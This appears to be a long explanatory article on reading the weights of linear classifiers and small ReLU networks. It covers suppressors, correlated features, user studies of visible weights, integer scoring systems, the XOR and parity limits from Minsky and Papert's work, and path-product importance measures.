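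Gjølbye and colleagues extend the method to nonlinear models. They first fit a linear model to the nonlinear one's behaviour near an input, then calculate a pattern from the linear model's weights and the nearby training examples. In their test case, the class depends on the product of two signals. Two features each mix one of the signals with the same disturbance, and a third records only the disturbance. Three common explanation methods gave this third feature substantial importance, while the new method gave it almost none. But the correction probably needs a fairly large neighbourhood. Within a very small one, even features that are strongly correlated across the whole dataset are almost uncorrelated, so the pattern would be nearly the same as the weights.

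### How often suppressors get high weights

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, object that Haufe and colleagues' examples are special cases with weak signals. They took five minutes of resting activity from electrodes implanted in one epilepsy patient, cut it into trials of two made-up conditions, and added an artificial signal to the trials of one condition. They varied the signal's strength and the number of channels containing it, from 2 to all 38. Then they trained two kinds of linear classifier and ranked the channels by their weights.

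Channels without the signal ranked high only when the signal was weak, and even then they seldom reached the top ten. Testing each channel separately, which many researchers treat as the safe alternative, also produced false positives, but when the signal was strong. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda conclude that weights can sometimes reflect the real differences between conditions, but that it is hard to know whether they do in a given dataset.

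Weights can still mislead when the signal is strong, however. If the class averages in the Gaussian example were ten times as far apart, both weights would be ten times as large, and channel 2 would still have twice the weight of channel 1. Channel 2 gets its weight from its correlation with channel 1, and Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda acknowledge that they did not vary the correlation between channels. They also had only 116 trials for 38,038 features, one for each channel and time point. With so few trials, a classifier can't learn the correlations in the noise well, and the penalty on its weights probably kept them close to the difference between the class averages, as very strong weight decay does. A classifier trained on far more data would be better able to use suppressors.

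### Correlated features and equally good weights

Suppressors make one set of weights misleading. When features are strongly correlated, many different sets of weights can also predict almost equally well. Suppose the email classifier gets two more features, the counts of "terms" and "conditions", and that in the training emails these words always appear together. Only the sum of their two weights then affects the scores. Here are three ways to give them a total weight of 2 for promotion:

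| "terms" | "conditions" | sum of absolute weights | sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | −3 | 8 | 34 |

All three classifiers give the same probabilities for every training email, so accuracy on such emails cannot show which one is right. They differ on an email about weather conditions, where one occurrence of "conditions" contributes 0, 1 or −3 to the promotion logit. Someone who saw only the third set of weights might conclude that "conditions" is rare in promotions, when it is just as common there as "terms".

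Without a penalty, the starting values determine which of these sets training reaches. Because the features are always equal, each training step changes both weights by the same amount. The gap between the weights therefore never changes, so if both start at zero, they end up equal.

If a few emails contain one word without the other, the minimum is usually unique again, but those few emails determine how the total is divided between the two weights. In ordinary linear regression with two features, a correlation of *r* between them multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by 1/(1 − *r*²), which is about 50 when *r* is 0.99. Retraining on a new sample from the same source could change the weights a lot, or even reverse a sign, while the predictions stay nearly the same.

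A penalty on the weights makes the choice less arbitrary. The L2 penalty (weight decay) is the sum of the squared weights, so it favours an equal split. The L1 penalty, which the Lasso uses, is the sum of the absolute weights. It rules out 5 and −3 but is the same for the other two sets. When two features are nearly equal, the L1 penalty tends to set the weight of the slightly less useful one to zero.

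Both penalties therefore make the weights easier to reproduce, but the weights then reflect the penalty as well as the data. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) lists this among the reasons maps of weights are hard to interpret, along with suppressors and the arbitrary choice between equally informative features. *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates* (Huber, Kovalerchuk and Recaido, 2023) adds that a penalty can remove a cause and keep its consequence. For example, a medical classifier could drop infection as a feature and keep fever, if fever happened to predict the outcome slightly better in the training data.

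Penalties on the weights don't solve the problem of suppressors either. In Haufe and colleagues' simulations, the correlation between the weights and the true pattern rose from 0.44 to 0.65 with an L1 penalty and to 0.76 with an L2 penalty, still well below the 0.96 or more that the estimated patterns reached. A classifier with only a few nonzero weights can detect a signal present in many channels, so a short list of weights doesn't mean that the signal is confined to a few places. Researchers who expect it to be confined can apply the penalty to the pattern instead.

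Haufe and colleagues also mention a way to locate information without reading weights. Researchers train a separate classifier on each small region of the brain and compare the accuracies. If a classifier performs better than chance on new data, its region contains information about the class, whatever the individual weights are.

### What people do with visible weights

Many people who use a model want to know what it will predict and when to distrust it, rather than to study the data. The weights show what the model will predict and give clues about when to distrust it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 participants recruited online, that tested whether people benefit from seeing a model's weights.

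The participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear regression, which is also a weighted sum but predicts a number instead of a class. One version of the model used only two features:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

The other version kept these three numbers and added weights for six more features, including the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the weights, while others were shown the model as a black box. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and, after rounding, the same predictions for ordinary apartments, so any difference in behaviour on those apartments came from how the model was presented.

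In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. One of the five groups had no model. For each new apartment, people in the other four guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price.

People who saw the two-feature model's weights were clearly the best at guessing its predictions, while those who saw the eight-feature model's weights guessed worse than the other three groups. But people who saw the two-feature model's weights followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. On ordinary apartments, following the model more closely would have helped, because it was more accurate than the participants were, even after they had seen its predictions. Participants still did better with any of the models than without one.

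The last two apartments were included because the model overprices them. Each bathroom adds $350,000 whatever the number of bedrooms, so the model's prices are too high for small apartments with many bathrooms. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature version of the model priced it at $1.19 million. The other was an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, which the model priced at about $1.5 million. People who saw the weights stayed closer to the model's price for the invented apartment than people who didn't, so they were worse at correcting the mistake.

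The table shows how visible weights affected the correction of such mistakes in all four experiments.

| experiment | participants | what changed | effect of visible weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | (first version) | worse on the more unusual apartment |
| 2 | 750 | prices divided by ten, to match typical US homes | worse on the more unusual apartment |
| 3 | 1,000 | people estimated every price before seeing the model | no significant difference |
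| 4 | 800 | some people saw a warning about unusual apartments | worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people who see the weights have too much information to take in and overlook the odd combination of rooms. The third and fourth experiments fit this explanation, since making an estimate first and reading a warning both draw attention to the apartment. But the fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, which has just two weights and a constant to take in. The warning also told participants to take the unusual layout into account, which is a strong hint. Perhaps people who could follow the arithmetic found the result more convincing.

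The researchers used the weights to find the model's mistakes. They saw that the model added as much to the price for a third bathroom as for the first, so they knew which apartments to invent, and they note that this would have been harder with a black box. Their participants saw the same weights but judged one apartment at a time. Checking the weights for implausible consequences before the model is used seems a better way to catch mistakes than displaying them next to every prediction.

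Correlated features may have caused some of the trouble with the eight-feature model. Its weight for the total number of rooms was negative because bedrooms and bathrooms had their own weights. The weight was therefore the effect of adding a room that was neither a bedroom nor a bathroom while keeping the apartment the same size. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that some participants found the minus sign confusing or thought it was an error.

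Later studies have used different tasks, so they test generalization more than replication. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, showed 796 people bar charts of the most important features in two models of Airbnb prices and asked which model would be more accurate. Some charts showed the weights of linear models, and others showed random numbers as a placebo. The number of features in a chart, from 1 to 19, had no detectable effect on the answers.

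With a dataset of 19 numeric features, people who saw the weights of a linear model with an L2 penalty chose correctly between two models 55.1 percent of the time, compared with 49.5 percent for people who saw random numbers as a placebo. When the dataset had eight more features, most of them yes-or-no categories, people who saw the weights were right only 46.7 percent of the time, compared with 60.2 percent for the placebo group. Since random numbers can't help anyone choose, Dinu and colleagues suspect that the placebo group just picked the model with the lower displayed error. That rule was right for six of the ten pairs in this version, so the weights may have distracted people from the displayed error, which was a better clue.

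A more recent experiment, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), asked people to predict bicycle demand with help from either a black box or a transparent model, which came with plots of each feature's effect. The average error was 108.75 with the transparent model and 115.90 with the black box, but the difference was not statistically significant. So people can use a few visible weights to predict what a model will do, but there is little evidence so far that seeing the weights leads to better decisions.

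### Small whole-number weights

If people can use only a few weights, one solution is to train models that have only a few. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* cites experiments by Lage and colleagues in which how well people could predict the output of a set of if-then rules depended on the size of the set and the number of separate concepts in it. Doctors and criminologists already use scoring systems in which a few facts about a case are each worth a small whole number of points, which a person can add up by hand.

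The rule for promotion and work in the toy email classifier is a scoring system of this kind. Each "offer" is worth 2 points, each "meeting" −3 and each "mum" 1, and a positive total means promotion. If training had instead produced weights of 0.41, −0.62 and 0.19, with no bias, multiplying them all by 5 would change no predicted class and would give 2.05, −3.10 and 0.95, which round to the same points. If no word appears more than six times, rounding changes the total by at most 0.9. Any nonzero points total is at least 1 away from zero, so the two classifiers can disagree only when the points add up to zero.

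Rounding works less well when there are many features or when the points have to be very small, because the rounding errors add up. Ustun and Rudin therefore search for the best whole-number weights directly. Their method minimizes

share of training examples misclassified + *C* × number of nonzero weights,

with each weight restricted to a list of allowed values, such as the whole numbers from −10 to 10. The constant *C* is the price of a feature in accuracy. With 1,000 training examples and a *C* of 0.005, a feature earns its place only if it prevents more than five errors. This is much easier to explain to a doctor than the strength of an L1 penalty.

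Counting errors also makes the weights less sensitive to wrong labels than cross-entropy does, because a 7 labelled as a 1 counts as only one error, however confidently the classifier calls it a 7. But the error count isn't convex and has no useful gradient, so gradient descent can't minimize it. Ustun and Rudin instead use integer programming, which searches through combinations of allowed values and can be slow on large datasets. The resulting model also gives no probabilities, so Ustun and Rudin replace the error count with the logistic loss for users who need them.

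Whole-number weights can provably match the training accuracy of any linear classifier if the list of allowed values is long enough. Short lists reduce accuracy somewhat, but the loss was small in experiments.

The method can also fix the sign of a weight in advance. Ustun and Rudin note that the signs in many linear models contradict what experts believe, because the features are correlated, and that people more readily accept a model that agrees with what they already know. Fixing the sign could rule out the apartment model's negative weight for rooms. But a weight may be useful even if its sign looks wrong. In the heartbeat example, a ban on negative weights would set the weight of channel 2 to zero and leave the heartbeat in the score.

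Huber and colleagues object to weighted sums in medicine for a different reason. They ask what it could mean to add a tumour's size to its shape and its percentage growth, and whether any doctor would operate on the basis of such a total. In a logistic regression, the sum has a meaning because each weight converts its feature into log-odds, which puts all the contributions in the same unit. Doctors may still not find log-odds persuasive, and Huber and colleagues prefer decision trees and logical rules. The simplest scoring systems are both weighted sums and logical rules. If each of five symptoms is worth one point and the threshold is three, the score is equivalent to the rule "at least three of these five symptoms".

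A short score is easy to apply, but a symptom worth zero points can still be a sign of the disease. Similarly, a gene that a Lasso leaves out can still be associated with the disease if it is correlated with a gene that the Lasso keeps.

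## Problems that no single linear layer can solve

A feature can also get a weight of zero because it matters only in combination with another feature. For example, two switches at the top and bottom of a staircase can control the same light. Flipping either switch changes the light, but nobody can tell from one switch alone whether the light is on. If each switch position is coded as 0 or 1, the light can follow the XOR rule, meaning it is on when exactly one switch is at 1.

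### Why no weights compute XOR

A linear classifier with two classes answers "yes" when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* is above zero. Here the weights and the bias are the differences between the row for "yes" and the row for "no". To compute XOR, they would have to meet four conditions:

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | correct answer | condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | *b* < 0 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | *w*₁ + *b* > 0 |
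| 0 | 1 | yes | *w*₂ + *b* > 0 |
| 1 | 1 | no | *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* < 0 |

Adding the two conditions for "yes" gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0. Adding the two for "no" gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* < 0. These inequalities contradict each other, so no weights compute XOR. In the plane, the convex hulls of the two classes are the diagonals of a square, which cross at its centre, so no line can separate the classes.

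*Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (Minsky and Papert, 1967) starts from four such inequalities for the opposite rule, "both inputs are the same", and then gives a second argument that also works for larger problems. Swapping the two inputs never changes the correct answer, so if some set of weights worked, swapping the weights would also work. The average of the two sets would work too, and it gives both inputs the same weight, so the score depends only on how many inputs are on. For XOR, the score would have to be negative when no inputs are on, positive when one is on, and negative when both are on. But each input that is turned on changes the score by the same amount, so the score can't rise and then fall.

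### What training does with XOR

Suppose the four combinations are equally common and we train a linear classifier on them with cross-entropy. For each combination, let *m* be the score's distance from zero, positive if the score is on the correct side and negative otherwise. The four values are −*b*, *w*₁ + *b*, *w*₂ + *b* and −(*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b*), which add up to zero whatever the weights are.

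The loss on an example is log(1 + *e*^−*m*), which is strictly convex in *m*, so for a fixed total of the *m* values, the average loss is lowest when they are all equal. Here the total is zero, so the only minimum is where every *m* is zero, which requires *b*, *w*₁ and *w*₂ to be zero. The classifier then gives both answers a probability of one half for every input, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.693.

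A linear classifier can do better than this on accuracy alone. With weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of −0.5, it computes "at least one input is on" and gets three of the four combinations right. But its average loss is 0.781, because it gives the wrong answer a high probability when both inputs are on. Training from these weights would shrink them to zero, and accuracy would fall from 75 percent to chance.

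The zero weights correctly describe the trained model, which ignores its inputs. They would mislead anyone who concluded from them that the switches don't affect the light, because the two switches together determine it. The activation patterns of Haufe and colleagues wouldn't help either. Each switch is on in half of the "yes" cases and half of the "no" cases, so its covariance with the answer is zero. Testing each switch separately fails for the same reason.

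XOR disappears from the weights this completely only when the combinations are balanced. Suppose both switches are on in 1 percent of cases and the other three combinations make up 33 percent each. Training then gives each switch a weight of about 6.9, with a bias of about −3.5, and the classifier is right 99 percent of the time. Someone reading these weights would conclude that each switch turns the light on. When both are on, the classifier gives odds of about 33,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer, and the weights don't show that this case is an exception.

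### How many rules are linear

A Boolean function gives a yes-or-no answer for every combination of yes-or-no inputs. Two inputs have four combinations, so there are 2⁴, or 16, such functions. Each one labels the four corners of a square, and a linear classifier can reproduce all of them except XOR and its opposite. Of the other 14, two always give the same answer, four depend on a single input, four give "yes" for exactly one combination and four give "no" for exactly one.

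The share falls quickly as inputs are added. The counts below come from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) entry *Number of threshold functions of n or fewer variables*.

| inputs | Boolean functions | linearly separable | share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 256 | 104 | 40.6% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,882 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 4,294,967,296 | 94,572 | 0.002% |

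Only about one in 1.2 trillion Boolean functions of six inputs is linearly separable. Cover's formula gives 128 linearly separable labellings for eight points in general position in three-dimensional space, but the eight corners of a cube have only 104 because the four corners of each face lie in one plane.

These shares exaggerate how often a linear classifier will fail in practice. Most Boolean functions of five inputs are arbitrary lists of 32 answers that nobody would want to learn, while many rules people care about are linear, such as "at least three of these five symptoms". The count also excludes any function that no linear classifier gets entirely right, even if one classifier gets 31 of the 32 input combinations right.

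### A few errors or nothing learned

When a few stray examples make two classes linearly inseparable, as may be the case for some pairs of MNIST digits, a linear classifier can still label nearly all the other examples correctly, but it learns nothing from balanced XOR.

Comparing the average input of each class tests for the second kind of failure. *LEACE* (2023), a paper about removing information from the data a model works with, proves that no linear classifier can get a lower cross-entropy than a constant guess if and only if all the classes have the same average input. XOR meets this condition because both of its classes have an average input of (½, ½).

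The first training step from zero weights moves each row in the direction of its class average minus the overall average. If every class average equals the overall average and the biases already match the class frequencies, the step is zero and the loss is at its minimum. If the averages differ, a small enough step lowers the loss, as on MNIST, where the digits have clearly different averages.

The proof in *LEACE* also covers the other convex losses. Replacing every example with the average of its class can't raise the expected loss of a linear classifier. If all the class averages are the same, the replacements are identical, so the classifier gives them all the same score. Therefore, no linear classifier can have a lower expected loss on the original examples than the best constant guess.

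Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built an image version of XOR to test methods for explaining neural networks. Each 64-by-64-pixel image has a T shape near one corner and an L shape near the opposite one, on a background such as random noise. In one class, the shapes are both brighter or both darker than the background, while in the other, one is brighter and one is darker. In both classes, each shape brightens the pixels under it as often as it darkens them, so the average images are the same and the best template is blank. Two kinds of neural network with hidden layers classified at least 99.9 percent of the test images correctly.

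In another of their tasks, the class determines which shape appears, but the shape multiplies the background noise instead of being added to it. This changes how much the pixels under the shape vary but leaves their average at zero, so a linear classifier again has nothing to learn from. This task doesn't require comparing pixels, however, and a linear classifier could detect the difference if each pixel were squared first.

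*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that when two classes have equal averages, a linear score may still rank examples of one class above those of the other, but that a classifier trained to the minimum of the logistic loss gives every example the same score. Suppose the classes are equally common and a single feature is always 1 in the positive class. In the negative class, it is 0 three-quarters of the time and 4 otherwise, so both averages are 1. The rule "positive if the feature is above 0.5" is right 87.5 percent of the time, yet minimizing the logistic loss sets the weight to zero. The zero weight alone isn't enough to tell whether the cause is an interaction, as in XOR, or a few extreme values, as here. Plotting the feature for each class would reveal the extreme values, but detecting XOR requires looking at both features together.

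### Adding products of the inputs

XOR becomes linearly separable if the classifier gets a third feature, the product *x*₁*x*₂, which is 1 only when both inputs are on. The score

*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂ − 0.5

is 0.5 when exactly one input is on and −0.5 otherwise. Whether classes are linearly separable therefore depends on the features as well as on the examples. The single feature |*x*₁ − *x*₂| would also be enough, but someone who chooses that feature has already solved the problem.

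The new weights are harder to read. The weight of 1 for *x*₁ is its effect only when *x*₂ is 0. When *x*₂ is 1, the product term changes that effect to −1. The weights also depend on how we code the inputs. If "off" is −1 instead of 0, the score −*x*₁*x*₂ computes XOR, and both inputs have individual weights of zero.

Minsky and Papert prove that the same trick works for every Boolean function. For each combination of inputs where the function is 1, they form a product that contains *x* for every input that is 1 and (1 − *x*) for every input that is 0. This product is 1 for that combination and 0 for all others, so the sum of these products equals the function. For XOR, the sum is *x*₁(1 − *x*₂) + (1 − *x*₁)*x*₂. Multiplying out the brackets gives a weighted sum of products of inputs, which for XOR is *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂.

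Minsky and Papert call this the positive normal form, and each function has only one. The output with all inputs off fixes the constant. The output with only one input on then fixes that input's weight, the output with two on fixes the weight of their product, and so on. In XOR, the product's weight is −2 because each input alone adds 1, but the output with both on must be 0. By contrast, when two features always occur together, weight can be shifted from one to the other without changing the output.

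The drawback is the number of features. With *n* inputs there are 2^*n* products, counting the constant. Twenty inputs need up to 1,048,576 weights, and an image of 784 black or white pixels would need up to about 10^236. Using only products of pairs is more practical, but an MNIST image has 306,936 pairs of pixels, about five times the number of training images. By Cover's count, a classifier with that many weights could probably fit nearly any labels, including random ones.

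### Order, or how much each feature has to see

To determine how large the products have to be for a given problem, Minsky and Papert consider classifiers that add up the weighted results of yes-or-no tests, each of which depends on some of the pixels in a black-and-white image. The order of a property is the smallest number *k* for which some classifier of this kind detects the property using only tests that depend on at most *k* pixels. Apart from trivial properties, which are true of every image or of none, a linear classifier on raw pixels can detect exactly the properties of order 1, so it cannot detect XOR, which has order 2.

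Some properties that seem to depend on the whole image have a low order. An image has exactly *M* lit pixels if 1 − (*n* − *M*)² is above zero, where *n* is the number of lit pixels. *n*² equals the number of lit pixels plus twice the number of lit pairs, so this score is a weighted sum of single pixels and pairs, and the order is at most 2. XOR is the case of two pixels with *M* = 1. A solid figure is convex if no two of its points have a dark point halfway between them, so tests of three pixels are enough. Tests of four pixels are enough to recognise the outline of a complete circle, because three points determine a circle and a fourth can be checked against it.

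Other properties have no such limit. Minsky and Papert prove that the order of "all lit pixels form one connected figure" grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of pixels in the image. Combining two properties of order 1 can have the same effect. If an image is divided into regions A, B and C, "A has more lit pixels than C" and "B has more lit pixels than C" each have order 1, but the order of "A and B both have more lit pixels than C" grows without limit as the regions grow.

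Parity, the question of whether the number of inputs that are on is odd, is the extreme case. At least one test has to look at every input. The proof extends the argument from swapped inputs:

1. Suppose a classifier computes the parity of *n* inputs with tests that each look at no more than *k* of them. By the normal form, each test is a weighted sum of products of at most *k* inputs, so the whole score is too.
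2. Rearranging the inputs doesn't change how many are on, so the classifier would still be right if its weights were rearranged in the same way. Averaging over all rearrangements gives a classifier that is also right and has the same weight for all products of the same size.
3. If *m* inputs are on, the number of products of *j* inputs that equal 1 is (*m* choose *j*), which is a polynomial in *m* of degree *j*. The score is therefore a polynomial in *m* of degree at most *k*.
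4. This polynomial has to be negative at 0, positive at 1, negative at 2, and so on up to *n*. It crosses zero at least *n* times, so its degree is at least *n*, and *k* can't be smaller than *n*.

If the tests are plain products, a classifier for parity needs every one of them, and leaving out a single product makes the problem unsolvable. The weights also become huge. For three inputs, the normal form is

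*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2(*x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₃ + *x*₂*x*₃) + 4*x*₁*x*₂*x*₃,

and the weight doubles in size with each further input in the product. For 20 inputs, the product of all of them has a weight of −524,288. Minsky and Papert show that other weights can't avoid this growth if the scores for odd and even are to stay a fixed distance apart. They calculate that storing the weights would take more memory than storing a list of all the even patterns.

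So a weighted sum of products can represent parity, and every weight has an exact meaning, but nobody would learn much by reading a million of them. A person who can look at the inputs one after another needs to remember only whether the number of active inputs so far is odd or even. Parity is difficult for a classifier that adds up separate pieces of evidence because, when all patterns are equally common, any incomplete set of inputs contains no evidence about the parity of the whole.

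### Templates and shifted images

We can use the same averaging argument to show that a template is limited in what it can recognise. Suppose a template with a threshold correctly classifies every black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels by whether it has some property. Suppose also that shifting an image, with pixels pushed off one edge reappearing at the opposite edge, never changes whether it has the property.

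If we shift the template instead of the image, it must still give the right answer every time. There are 784 such shifts, and adding up all the shifted templates and their thresholds gives another classifier that is always right. Each weight of the original template lands once on every pixel, so all the pixels in the sum have the same weight, and the score is this weight times the number of lit pixels. A linear classifier can therefore detect such a property only if the property is having more, or fewer, than a certain number of lit pixels.

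Minsky and Papert prove this for any transitive group of permutations, meaning a group of rearrangements that can move any pixel to any other pixel's position. A single linear layer therefore cannot even detect when exactly one pixel is lit, regardless of its position, because that requires two limits on the count, more than zero and fewer than two. It also cannot tell a T from an L of the same size if both can appear anywhere.

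One of the tasks Clark and colleagues used is almost this problem. Their T and L shapes appear at random positions, rotated by a random multiple of 90 degrees, but always entirely inside the image. Both shapes consist of four equal blocks, so away from the border they cover each pixel equally often. The averages of the two classes can therefore differ only near the border, and a linear classifier would have very little to distinguish them by. A convolutional network classified at least 99.9 percent of these images correctly, and a network of dense layers classified between 88.9 and 99.5 percent correctly, depending on the background.

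MNIST templates work well because the digits are centred. If the digits were equally likely to appear anywhere in the image, with wrap-around at the edges, each class average would be a uniform grey square. The trained templates would be uniform too, so the classifier could use only the total amount of ink. That might distinguish a thin 1 from a heavy 8, but not a 6 from a 9 drawn with the same amount of ink.

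A programmer could keep a good template for the digit 3, try it at every position and use the best match. The theorem doesn't apply to this method because taking the highest of several scores isn't linear. Adding the scores instead would be equivalent to using the uniform template.

### The dispute over *Perceptrons*

Minsky and Papert expanded this work into the 1969 book *Perceptrons*. According to a popular account, the book stopped research on neural networks for more than a decade by showing that they couldn't compute XOR. In *Keynote Address, NECC June 1991*, Papert (1991) said he was seen as "a kind of villain" because many people read the book as proof that neural networks were the wrong approach to AI.

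In Minsky and Papert's sense, a perceptron is a weighted sum of tests, and it can compute XOR if one test looks at both inputs. XOR is therefore a poor example of their main results, which concern problems such as parity and connectedness. If each test can look at only a fixed number of inputs, a perceptron can't solve these problems once the image is large enough. Better training methods don't help, because no suitable weights exist.

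Minsky compared *Perceptrons* to the Necronomicon, a fictional book in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, as "often cited but never read". *Minsky The Theorist*, an essay by two writers on complexity theory, quotes this remark and suggests that the book was misunderstood because it contained the first strong proofs that a large class of circuits can't compute certain functions, more than ten years before such proofs became a major topic in computer science.

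In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) admits that there was "some hostility" behind the research for *Perceptrons*, and a worry that money and effort were going into misguided applications of neural networks. But Papert denies that the aim was to end the field, and points out that more than half of the book is about surprising things perceptrons can do. Papert blames the book's reception on AI researchers' habit of looking for one mechanism that explains all intelligence, which led them to treat a proof of a mechanism's limits as a judgment on the whole approach.

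By then, other researchers had trained a network with a hidden layer to compute XOR. Papert was not very impressed, because the network had taken 2,232 training cycles to learn a table with four entries. It is much easier to learn to output 1 only for (1, 0), or only for (0, 1), and each of these rules is linearly separable. Papert took the slow learning of XOR, which combines the two rules, as a mild example of a slowdown that could become enormous in larger problems, and warned that networks that worked on toy examples would scale very badly. That warning has not held up well as a general forecast, since the leading image and language models are now very large networks with many layers.

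The 1967 paper doesn't fully support either side. In it, Minsky and Papert show that a machine with two layers of weighted sums and thresholds can solve parity with about one intermediate unit per input, so they didn't hide what a second layer could do. They also write that they don't understand such machines very well. Yet they are "quite certain" that these machines can't recognize the deeper geometric properties, and they offer only conjectures to support this.

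## Why the weights of a network with a hidden layer cannot be read the same way

A hidden layer of two ReLU units is enough to compute XOR, and anyone can check a network that small by hand. There are several ways to set its weights. Here are two of them, where relu(*z*) is *z* when *z* is positive and 0 otherwise:

- network A: relu(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − 2 relu(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)
- network B: relu(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + relu(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

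| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | units of A | output of A | units of B | output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 and 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

In network A, one unit counts the inputs that are on. The other is active only when both inputs are on, and its outgoing weight of −2 then cancels the count. In network B, each unit is active when one particular input is on and the other is off.

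### Multiplying weights along paths

Without the ReLUs, multiplying the two layers' matrices would give the exact weight of each input. This multiplies the weights along each path from the input to the output and adds up the products. In A, the two paths from *x*₁ give 1 × 1 = 1 and 1 × (−2) = −2, for a total of −1. In B, they give 1 and −1, for a total of 0. In each network, *x*₂ has the same total as *x*₁.

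In both networks, turning on *x*₁ raises the output by 1 when *x*₂ is off and lowers it by 1 when *x*₂ is on. Because the sign of this effect depends on *x*₂, no single number can describe it. If we read these totals as the weights of a linear classifier, we would wrongly conclude that turning on an input always lowers the output of A by 1 and never changes the output of B.

The totals are wrong because they count every path, but a path has an effect only while its ReLU unit is active. In B, the total of 0 adds the effects of two units that are never active together, because *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₂ − *x*₁ can't both be positive.

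Path products also ignore the biases, which help determine when a unit becomes active. If we change the −1 in A to −3, that unit stays inactive for all four input combinations. The network then outputs the number of inputs that are on, so each input always adds 1, but the path products are still −1.

Researchers use path products to judge which inputs matter. The R package NeuralNetTools has a function that computes them, described in the manual page *Variable importance using connection weights*. The method comes from *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* (Olden, Joy and Death, 2004), which tested it on simulated data with known relationships. The average similarity between the true and estimated rankings of the inputs was 0.92, compared with 0.28 to 0.74 for other methods. So path products can work well when each input pushes the output mostly in one direction.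 They would fail on network B, where both inputs matter but both totals are zero.

The manual lists the method's ability to handle several hidden layers as an advantage. But *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (2019) argues that such measures are unlikely to work well in deeper networks, because an inactive unit's outgoing weights don't reflect its importance.

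In *Type 2 diabetes prediction without labs*, Kiran, Xie and colleagues (2026) used path products to study how diet, sleep and mood are related in people who later developed diabetes and in people who stayed healthy. For each predicted variable, they trained 50 networks with hidden layers of 64 and 32 ReLU units, then took the median path product for each input. The sign often differed between networks. In the diabetes group, the score linking biscuit cereal to having seen a psychiatrist was positive in half the networks and negative in the other half. Kiran and colleagues suggest that low agreement could mean the relationship itself is fragmented.

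But the sign can also change when the behaviour of the network doesn't. The network

relu(2 − *x*₁ − *x*₂) − 2 relu(1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂)

gives exactly the same output as A whenever both inputs are between 0 and 1, yet its path products are +1 instead of −1. Disagreement between training runs is therefore weak evidence of anything unusual about the people in the data. Agreement is more informative. For example, all 50 networks for the healthy group gave white bread a negative score for insomnia. Even then, it would be safer to change the input and see how the predictions respond.

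The cancellation in B also occurs in large trained networks. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata et al., 2021) describes an example in InceptionV1, an image classifier with many layers. Some of its units detect the boundary between a finely textured area and a smooth one, whichever side the texture is on. These boundary detectors combine units that respond to texture on one side with units that respond to texture on the other. Earlier texture detectors excite a boundary detector in some contexts and inhibit it in others, but these effects cancel when the weights are multiplied across both layers, so the texture detectors appear to have no effect.

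Voss and colleagues still find such products useful in other cases. One unit in InceptionV1 detects black and white in the centre of its field of view. Its input comes from many units that distinguish black and white from colour. The multiplied weights showed that together these units detect an absence of colour in the centre, which is easier to understand than the separate connections.

The weights can also rule out some interactions. According to *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017), two inputs can interact only if both have paths to a common hidden unit. In relu(*x*₁) + relu(*x*₂), no hidden unit receives both inputs, so the effect of *x*₁ can't depend on *x*₂. But if a hidden unit receives all 784 pixels of an MNIST image, up to 2^784 combinations of pixels could interact, and the weights don't directly show which of these matter.

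### Different weights for the same function

We can swap the two hidden units of A, along with their weights and biases, without changing any output. As *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes, a layer with *d* hidden units can be ordered in *d*! ways, which is about 8 × 10^47 for 40 units. So there is no reason to expect the fifth unit in one network to do the same job as the fifth unit in another, whereas the fifth row in a linear classifier always belongs to the same class.

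We can also multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive *α* and divide its outgoing weights by *α* without changing the network's function. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) derives this from the rule that relu(*αz*) = *α* relu(*z*). For example, relu(*x*₁ + *x*₂) equals ½ relu(2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂). The size of a hidden unit's incoming weights therefore means little without its outgoing weights. This rescaling doesn't work for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid and tanh.

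Neither symmetry is a serious obstacle to reading a network. We can scale every unit so that its incoming weight vector has length 1, then match similar units across networks. Path products don't change under either operation.

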